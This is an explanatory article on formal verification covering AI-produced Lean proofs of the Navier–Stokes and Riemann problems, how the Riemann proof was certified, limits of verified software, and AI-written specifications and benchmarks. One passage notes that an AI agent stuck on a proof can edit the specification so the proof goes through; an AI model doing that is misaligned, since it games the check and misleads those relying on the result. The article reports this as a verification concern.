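Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. It also reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, one has passed a machine check and the other still needs ordinary refereeing. OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository as Lean formalizations "of the results presented in" the paper. This could mean only the main theorems, but Lemma 8.6 is also a result in the paper, so a reader could easily assume that the Lean code covers it.

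Refereeing matters because AI-written proofs contain errors. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By 12 November, three of the papers without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog. The post warns that nobody had yet systematically done the necessary tests on the papers with Lean code.

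To check a written proof by machine, someone would have to translate every definition, lemma and step faithfully. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the result. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book in which Meta's researchers claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mostly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful.

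### An argument from undecidability

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They informally summarize the task as "harder than any computational problem", including the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs.

Suppose a textbook author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients. She defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. She sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

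The algebra is easy, but r may not exist. If p is 2x₁ − n, the equation has a solution for n = 0 but not for n = 1, so n* = 1 and r = 1/2. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no n* and no r. Bastounis and colleagues say a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark in the second case. Lean doesn't force the translator to refuse. Mathlib's function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so r becomes 1/(0 + 1) = 1 and Lean accepts a one-line proof.

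A translator that refuses exactly when it should must determine, for every polynomial, whether n* exists. A theorem by Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich connects this question to the halting problem. For any program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. Later work showed that nine unknowns are enough for such an equation. Determining whether n* exists can therefore mean determining whether a program runs forever on at least one input.

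This is harder than the halting problem. Someone with a device that correctly determines whether any program stops on a particular input could test inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until they found one on which the program runs forever. If there is no such input, the search never ends. Bastounis and colleagues then add more alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n*, and each layer makes the question harder, without limit.

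This theorem applies to a single procedure that must give the right answer for an infinite family of texts, so it doesn't imply that any particular text is hard to translate. For each of the two polynomials above, one line of arithmetic is enough to determine whether n* exists. The halting problem is similar. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but the factorial program discussed earlier stops for any nonnegative whole number because it lowers N by one on each pass.

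The argument also requires the translator to decide for itself whether r exists. A more cautious translator could make the hard question explicit by listing "n* exists" as a separate claim for the author to prove. Lean would then not accept the remark until someone proved that claim. The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", because it rules out only a translator that always gives a verdict and is never wrong. Human translators who can't tell whether n* exists would have to do the same.

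The undecidability result rules out a perfect automatic translator for all of mathematics, but it gives no reason to doubt a short statement made of well-understood terms. Experts can read such a statement and compare it with the original. The error rates measured on real textbooks are a better guide to how often translations fail.

### 17 million lines and no paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis he developed with Claude. It has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. The proof is about a third longer than the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

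Alpöge published a four-page note with the code but no readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he had a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. Without a readable proof to compare with the Lean proof, the checks could test only whether the formal theorem was true and whether it was the Riemann hypothesis.

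### Mathlib's definition and the textbook's

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, it is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

ζ extends in exactly one way to a differentiable function on all the complex numbers except 1. The extended function equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are its trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If this is true, the prime numbers stay very close to their expected average distribution.

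Mathlib contained a formal statement of the hypothesis well before Alpöge's proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe it as part of a larger project on zeta and related functions. The definition is essentially this:

`def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2`

The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes any complex number s and assumes that ζ(s) = 0, that s isn't 1, and that s isn't −2(n + 1) for any natural number n. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the last assumption excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The conclusion is that the real part of s is 1/2.

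Textbooks don't need the condition s ≠ 1, because ζ has no value at 1. Mathlib assigns it a value there anyway, as it does for division by 0, and that value of ζ(1) is about −0.98. Since this isn't 0, the condition makes no difference. If the value were 0, the formal hypothesis would be false without the condition, because 1 would be a zero whose real part isn't 1/2.

Some mistakes in excluding the trivial zeros would also be harmless. Writing −2n instead of −2(n + 1) would exclude 0 as well, but 0 isn't a zero of ζ, since ζ(0) = −1/2. But changing one character, so that `n : ℕ` becomes `n : ℂ`, would make the statement vacuous. Every complex number s equals −2(n + 1) for some complex n, so the assumptions would rule out every s.

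Many textbooks state the hypothesis only for zeros whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1. A list of problems in Lean on the American Institute of Mathematics website describes the hypothesis this way but uses Mathlib's definition for the formal statement. The two versions are equivalent because the only zeros of ζ outside this strip are the trivial ones.

The name `riemannZeta` could still refer to the wrong function, as the placeholder ranks did in the false proof of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. A reader doesn't have to follow Mathlib's complicated construction of ζ to check this, because Mathlib also contains proofs that its function equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1 and is differentiable everywhere except at 1. These two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1. Loeffler and Stoll's project also used its definitions to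 prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard to prove with a badly wrong definition.

Alpöge's files also state and prove a more general hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe, for example, how many primes end in 1 and how many in 3. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, gives the general hypothesis in words: every zero of such a function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. The proof doesn't cover similar conjectures about much broader families of L-functions.

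### The certification of 21 November

One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The communities used four criteria from Buzzard's post:

1. The statement is correct. It is the one in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it.
2. The library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
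3. The library proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to it.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof.

For the first criterion, people had to judge only one line and the definitions it depends on, and they had done most of this work before the proof existed. Alpöge and Claude didn't write the statement, so they could not choose a convenient translation.

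Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. The table draws on Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with a few details from Head Topics.

| Check | Result | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | Missing or broken parts |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms | An invented axiom or an unfinished step |
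| Compare 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte | A changed definition of ζ or of the hypothesis |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | All accepted | A theorem that had bypassed the kernel |
| Run nanoda and con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in about 28 minutes and 3 minutes | A proof that exploits a bug in Lean's kernel alone |
| Run lean4lean on every file | All accepted, five of them only after he raised a limit on computation | The same |
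| Compare the five theorems with a separate file of statements | All match | A theorem with the right name but different content |

Using other checkers helped guard against bugs in Lean's kernel. Alpöge's library uses Lean 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed two more kernel bugs in version 4.34.0. Those bugs were present in 4.33.1 unless it also included the fixes. The Collatz disproof had also shown that one proof can get past two checkers.

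con-leche addresses this concern more directly. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that he had only just created this checker, which comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. According to the certification, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, provably cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Like any verified checker, con-leche still has a trusted base. Breitner adds that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

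Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so an AI system from the same company that had helped produce the proof also helped verify it. But he relied on the checkers, rather than Claude's output, to determine whether the proof was correct, and other people reproduced the exported proof on their own computers.

On 22 November, the day after the certification, his log still listed some full replays as in progress, as menow.fr noted. The communities had relied on results from several people, so his unfinished runs don't contradict their certification.

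Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is a useful test of the definition. One well-known equivalent limits how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a standard estimate. The vacuous version with `n : ℂ` contains no information about primes, so nobody could derive such a limit from it without proving the Riemann hypothesis by other means. A reader who is unsure about Mathlib's zeta function can also check a derived statement about primes that doesn't mention that function.

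### What mathematicians still had to do

The certification did not show anyone why the hypothesis is true. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Oxford number theorist James Maynard said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof had come from AI. He noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

The Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Under the prize rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said in early December that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge.

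On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a "found and formally verified" proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance. It also said that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute considers its rules to be about both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding, and Lean can establish only correctness. The update was more reserved about Navier–Stokes, referring to "claims" that the problem had been settled.

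Within two days, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo released a draft explaining the proof. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that by the end of November one team had compressed the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines and called it correct. If the report is accurate, the new version is about 230 times shorter than the original, and a group of specialists could realistically study it.

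Any written account of the proof could have the same problem as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Alpöge acknowledged that he isn't an expert in parts of the argument that Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He expected the Lean code to clear up any doubt. The code can settle doubts about the theorem, but it doesn't show whether the summary describes the proof accurately. Bastounis and colleagues point out that an English translation of a Lean proof must itself be checked for faithfulness, so mathematicians will have to read the explanations as carefully as any other new proof.

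## Why formally verified software still has bugs

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about a mathematical function, so a faithful statement and a valid proof are enough to establish it. A claim that a program works is partly about the machine that runs it, and a proof can cover a machine only through a description of it. A theorem that a program meets its specification therefore has this form:

If A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ all hold, then every run of program P satisfies specification S.

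The assumptions A₁ to Aₙ describe the processor, the compiler, the network, the disk and any unverified code that P depends on. If one of them is false on a particular computer, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply there. Users can therefore run into bugs in verified software even when the proof has no mistakes.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers proved in Isabelle that about 10,000 lines of code behave exactly as specified. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they had to take for granted:

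| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 handwritten lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Hardware | The processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The kernel handles the processor's caches correctly, and doing so doesn't affect its other behaviour |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a correct starting state |
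| Virtual memory | The developers found every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally |
| Direct memory access | No device overwrites the kernel's memory |
| Side channels (confidentiality proof only) | The model includes every way that information can leak |

The developers know that the last assumption is false. Their model leaves out timing, but a program might learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The confidentiality theorem covers only leaks through the kernel's stored data.

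Some devices, such as many network cards, use direct memory access to write to memory without going through the processor. Unlike an ordinary driver, a driver for one of these devices can break the kernel's security, so it needs to be verified too. The virtual memory assumption depends on human judgement, because Isabelle checked the conditions that the developers wrote down but couldn't detect whether they had missed one.

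The compiler isn't on the list because, on some processors, automatic tools prove that the machine code matches the C code. Users must then trust these tools instead of the compiler, and the seL4 project says two of them give less assurance than Isabelle.

The developers of the seL4 kernel report no functional correctness defects in its verified code since they finished the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, the kernel has had small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The developers have also found defects in configurations that the proof doesn't cover, such as the one for several processor cores. These are the developers' own reports, and they cover only departures from the specification, so they would not include behavior that the specification allowed but a user didn't expect.

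### Random programs and a verified compiler

A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler has a bug. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Csmith avoids operations whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so each program has only one correct result. Each program prints a number calculated from the final values of its variables. If the same program prints different numbers when compiled with two different compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong.

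"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs. All 11 compilers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of them was CompCert, whose developers had proved that much of it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles.

CompCert's first silent error came from a function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. The code CompCert produced returned 0, apparently because it compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads C code and works out its types. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to part of the front end.

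Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field that can't hold numbers below −32,768, but the model had no such limit, and CompCert put −44,432 there. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the number, as CompCert's developers had relied on it to do, so the build failed instead of producing a faulty program.

Yang and colleagues found wrong-code bugs in the middle end, the part that optimizes programs, of every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors using Csmith, their test-program generator. Csmith can't generate programs with floating-point numbers or strings, so some of CompCert went untested. But they had designed it to test middle ends, so it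 was a good test of the verified optimizations.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must agree with one another even when messages go missing or machines crash. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, tested the systems with faulty networks and disks, and spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Their list has 16 bugs:

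| System | Surrounding code | Specification | Verification tools | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The surrounding code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, connects the verified program to the network and disk. Five of its 11 bugs involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved resource limits. For example, networks can deliver a client request in parts, but Verdi's server treated the first part as the whole request and crashed. Another part of Verdi erased the old backup before it had finished writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data.

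One of the 11 bugs was in code that Verdi's developers had generated from verified code. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a verified function would call itself so many times that the server ran out of stack memory, which tracks unfinished function calls. Like the factorial program that fails on 32-bit numbers, the function was correct in a model that left out a limit of the real machine, in this case its finite memory.

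The IronFleet specification bug concerned repeated requests. A network can deliver a request twice, so a server has to recognize the second copy and ignore it. IronFleet's server did this, but the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn the protection off, and the altered server still passed verification. They also proved that, under the specification, a single request to a counter could leave it at any value. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include carrying out each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code explaining this.

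Chapar's specification bug was in a test program that checked a condition immediately after an `if` statement had established it, so the check could never fail. The most serious bug in the verification tools was in IronFleet's build program, which stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message and so missed any later notice that the underlying prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, the build program reported success for any code, even code that asserted something false. The researchers noticed the bug because a mismatched library in the IronFleet package made the prover crash.

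For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger, have far more users and do much more. Comparing protocol bugs is more informative, because they searched the verified protocols thoroughly.

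### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

Security researchers also prove properties of a protocol on paper, separately from any program that implements it. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and that an attacker can't impersonate either side.

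In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced KRACK, an attack on the same handshake. Encryption in WPA2 relies on a counter that must never repeat a value under the same key. Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could make a device install a key it was already using. This reset the counter, which could let the attacker read some of the traffic.

KRACK didn't contradict the proof, because the attacker never learned the key. The proof's model covered the messages and the key they produced, but not when a device installs the key or whether it can install it again. The Wi-Fi standard was also vague about this. Verifying a device's software against the 2005 model wouldn't have prevented the attack, since a device that reinstalled its key would still have met the specification. Manufacturers could fix their products with an update that prevented reinstallation.

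### A compression library written and proved by AI

In 2026 AI agents converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and proved theorems about the result, called lean-zip. Its main theorem is about a round trip. For every input x smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte),

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

A later version, which Lean presented in June, replaces the fixed limit with a maximum size chosen by the caller.

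This theorem alone is a weak specification, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. lean-zip also passed zlib's test suite and has other proofs about the compression format, which rule out this trivial solution. But the theorem covers decompression only of data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it may not apply when a user opens a file from a stranger.

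*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April experiment in which a Claude agent looked for faults in lean-zip. The agent was given the code without its theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up if it knew the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 programs ran lean-zip on more than 105 million altered inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults outside it.

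One bug was in the parser that reads archive files. It tried to reserve as much memory as a file's header specified, without checking the number, so a false size could crash the program. No theorems covered the parser. The other bug was in Lean's runtime. If a program requested an enormous amount of memory, the runtime's calculation overflowed and it reserved far too little, so data could spill into neighbouring memory. A Hacker News commenter later wrote that one of Lean's developers had fixed the runtime bug quickly.

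Commenters there objected to the post's title because nobody had found an error in anything Lean had proved. Others, including the post's author, replied that people run the whole program and don't care which layer crashes. Both descriptions are accurate, but the objectors' description is of little use to someone who doesn't know which code the proof covers. This is easy to lose track of, even in the post itself, which first describes all the code given to Claude as verified, including the archive handling, and later explains that nobody had verified the archive parser.

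Lean's kernel uses Lean's runtime, so a memory bug in the runtime can let a false proof through, as Selsam's did. Some commenters had thought a runtime bug mattered less because they believed it didn't affect the kernel.

### The dispute over libcrux

The company Cryspen maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library that includes ML-KEM. ML-KEM is a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, and it should remain secure against quantum computers. In *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust*, Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada (2024) announced that they had implemented ML-KEM in the programming language Rust and "formally verified its correctness". A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*, a language for proofs.

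On 5 February 2026, the cryptography auditing firm Symbolic Software published *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), which reported vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. A week later, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on the company's website with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He acknowledged several recent bugs, including one he had introduced himself. He described two of them, both in unverified code, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He added that not all of libcrux was verified yet, and that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise.

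Bhargavan also described nine years of experience with an older library, HACL*. The library has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Most of the bugs users found were in those 1,800 lines, which are about 1% of the code. Twice, the developers also found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and the proofs.

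Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, answered with three errors in the material used to verify ML-KEM. One was in the specification for expanding compressed numbers. For a number y stored in d bits, the standard requires 3329 × y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. One can round a fraction by adding half of its denominator to its numerator, dividing, and dropping the remainder:

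- Standard: (3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ
- Cryspen's specification: (3329y + 1664) / 2ᵈ

The number 1664 belongs in the compression formula, where the denominator is 3329. For d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software's claim that the two disagree on every input is slightly too strong, because both give 0 for d = 11 and y = 0.

The second error was a missing conversion. ML-KEM stores polynomials in two forms, and the encryption specification added a polynomial in one form to polynomials in the other, which gives a meaningless result. The third was a lemma that every output of a certain function fits in one bit, although the outputs have 12 bits.

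F* didn't report these errors because it never checked the relevant proofs. F* users can mark a module as admitted, which makes F* accept the module's proofs unchecked, much as Lean accepts `sorry`. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's build settings admitted the relevant modules by default, and none of its automatic checks turned on full verification. Yet Cryspen's status page listed those modules as verified. Bhargavan had written that all the code must pass verification before Cryspen accepts any change, which conflicts with Symbolic Software's account unless "all the code" excludes the admitted modules.

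In both specification cases, Symbolic Software agrees that the Rust code was correct and the specification was wrong. This supports Bhargavan's claim if "verified code" means the code that runs. But it also shows that nobody had completed the proof connecting that code to the specification, because correct code can't be proved to meet a wrong specification. Attempting the proof would have exposed the error, so Symbolic Software is wrong to argue that finished proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. The stronger criticism is that Cryspen labelled code as verified when it hadn't run the proofs.

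*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, reports 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the four is a wrong specification of a processor instruction used in ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, which Symbolic Software describes in *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026). The nine in unverified code were more dangerous to users. One was a byte-order mismatch between versions of the code for different processors, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a counter that could return to zero and repeat values that encryption requires to be unique, the same kind of failure as in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi.

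Cryspen later fixed several of the reported bugs, and an advisory in the GCVE database credits Nadim Kobeissi with reporting two of them first. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He found the same types of failure in both, but the developers differed in how they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically. In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examined hax itself. Proofs in F* apply to hax's translation of the Rust code, so a translation error could mean they describe a different program from the one that runs. Bhargavan had already included hax among the things users have to trust.

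### Why the errors gather at the edges

Completed and checked proofs removed the errors that are hardest to find by testing, such as a faulty optimization or a protocol that fails only after an unusual sequence of crashes. Most of the remaining bugs were at the boundary between verified code and whatever it relied on. Fonseca and colleagues found that the parts responsible for these bugs were typically a few hundred lines long.

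They explain this by redundancy. One mistake is enough to cause a failure in unverified code, while a failure in verified code also requires a defect in the specification or verifier that hides the mistake. IronFleet's specification had such a defect, but the server handled repeated requests correctly, so users never saw a wrong result. The developers of libcrux were similarly lucky with their two wrong specifications. The code surrounding the verified part lacks this second safeguard, and its programmers often have to guess what the verified part requires of a network, disk or file.

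The evidence comes from one kernel, one compiler, three research prototypes and a few libraries, so it can't give a general bug rate for verified software. It also includes exceptions, such as the verified function that exhausted its stack. Proofs didn't prevent failures that the specifications left out, including excessive memory use and timing leaks. Checking code against a specification also helps less if both come from the same misunderstanding, because the proof can then succeed even though both are wrong.

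## Specifications written by AI, and specifications that fall out of date

Until recently, the people who proved programs correct usually wrote the specifications too. AI models now write many of them, often from a sentence or two of English. An AI agent that gets stuck on a proof can also edit the specification, which makes it harder to know what the finished proof establishes.

### From a request to a postcondition

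*Intent Formalization* (2026), by Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research, describes the task of turning a request in ordinary language into conditions that a computer can check. The conditions can be a few tests, assertions that the program checks as it runs, or a full specification for a proof. If the specification is complete enough, a tool can generate the program from it. Researchers have produced parsers for 20 network formats this way, using AI agents to translate the official standards into specifications. Nobody has to prove that such a parser meets its specification, but if the agents misread the standard, the parser will contain the same mistake.

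Lahiri distinguishes intent formalization from autoformalization, which starts from a complete text, because a request for a program usually leaves something out. His example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list (1, 2, 3, 2, 4), this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives (1, 2, 3, 4), or deleting every number that occurs more than once, which gives (1, 3, 4). AI models typically write code for the first reading, and a user who wanted the second may not notice.

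A postcondition is a condition that a function's output must meet, and a precondition is one that its input must meet. For the second reading, Lahiri gives a postcondition with two parts:

1. Every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input.
2. Every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the output.

A specification is too weak if it allows a wrong output and too strong if it forbids a right one. Lahiri calls a specification complete if it rejects wrong outputs and sound if it accepts right ones. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) swaps the two terms, so "too weak" and "too strong" are less ambiguous.

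### Counting the wrong outputs

One way to measure weakness is to take a right output, alter it in several ways and count how many of the altered versions the postcondition rejects. Suppose the user wants the remaining numbers in their original order. A third condition can require this:

3. The output is the input with zero or more items deleted.

For the input (1, 2, 3, 2, 4), the right output is (1, 3, 4). Six altered outputs give these results:

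| Altered output | Error | Condition 1 only | Conditions 1 and 2 | All three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | Keeps one copy of 2 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| (1, 3, 5) | Changes 4 to 5 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| (1, 3) | Omits 4 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| | Omits everything | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| (1, 1, 3, 4) | Repeats 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
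| (4, 3, 1) | Reverses the order | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| **Rejected** | | **2 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **6 of 6** |

All three versions accept the right output here, and also for the inputs (5, 5) and (7). The right output for (7) is (7).

Lahiri presents conditions 1 and 2 as capturing the user's intent, but they allow (1, 1, 3, 4), which has a duplicate that wasn't in the input. Adding condition 3 leaves only one possible output for any input, because deleting items can't repeat a number that occurs once in the input or change the order of the numbers that remain.

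The score depends on which altered outputs the tester tries. If the tester had tried only the first four, conditions 1 and 2 would have scored 100%. The score also depends on what the user wants. If the order doesn't matter, (4, 3, 1) is a correct output, and condition 3 is too strong.

A specification that is too strong is just as easy to miss. Someone might add a requirement that the output be shorter than the input, since the function removes duplicates. This holds for (1, 2, 3, 2, 4), but (1, 3, 4) has no duplicates, so its correct output is the same length. No correct program could meet the new requirement, and a test on the first list wouldn't reveal the problem.

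Reading a specification carefully doesn't always catch such errors. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the output to be in both arrays and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it. Software found the weakness by trying altered outputs.

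An imperfect postcondition can still catch bugs. AI-written postconditions caught about one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects. To catch a bug, a postcondition only has to rule out one wrong output that the bug produces, whereas a proof of correctness needs a postcondition that rules out every wrong output.

### Who wrote the specifications in the benchmarks

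Proving that a program meets a specification is a different skill from writing the specification, and benchmarks don't all test both.

VERINA has 189 small programming tasks in Lean and scores models separately on code, specifications and proofs. People translated 49 tasks from existing ones in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for specifications. An AI model translated another 59, which people then corrected, and the other 81 came from students' work. At least two researchers reviewed each task. VERINA scores a model's specification by trying to prove that it matches the reference specification. If that fails, it compares the two on test cases.

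*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains handwritten Lean specifications for 161 problems. Each took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review. A model has to write its own specification without seeing the human-written one, then prove the two equivalent. It also has to write a program and prove that the program meets the human-written specification.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models a specification and asked only for a program and a proof that it meets the specification. The tasks use Lean, Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust). AI models had translated many of the specifications from another of these languages or from descriptions in ordinary language.

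| Benchmark | Author of the specifications used for proofs | Best result at specifying | Best result at proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | People, partly with AI translation | 52.3% | 4.9% for a general-purpose model, 11.2% for a specialized prover |
| CLEVER | People | 3 of 161 | 14 of 161 |
| Vericoding benchmark | People and AI translators | Not tested | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |

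These results are all for models from 2025. CLEVER's score for specifications is low partly because its scoring is stricter, and a model gets no credit for a good specification unless it also proves the equivalence. The vericoding percentages count a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it. The best single models solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of the model's successful proofs by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poorly translated ones, so roughly a quarter of the sampled proofs were valid but didn't show that the model had solved the intended task.

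Ye and colleagues also tested whether showing a model the correct code helps it write the specification. It helped little and sometimes made the results worse, although showing models a correct specification did help them write code. The first result matters for older software, where the code may be the only complete record of what the program does. A specification copied from code can also include the code's bugs.

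### Flaws in CLEVER's own specifications

In 2026, agents did much better on CLEVER and also found errors in it. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents could report that a mistake in a task made it impossible, and the researchers asked them to support such reports with arguments or counterexamples. Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were flawed. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

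Of the 80 faulty specifications, 48 had a slip in the Lean code. The most common slip, found in 15 of them, was writing "and" where the specification needed "if … then". To require that every item in a list be positive, one can write "for every i, if i is a position in the list, then the item at i is positive." With "and" instead, the condition requires every number i to be a position in the list, which no finite list can satisfy. Another 21 specifications were based on a misreading of the problem description.

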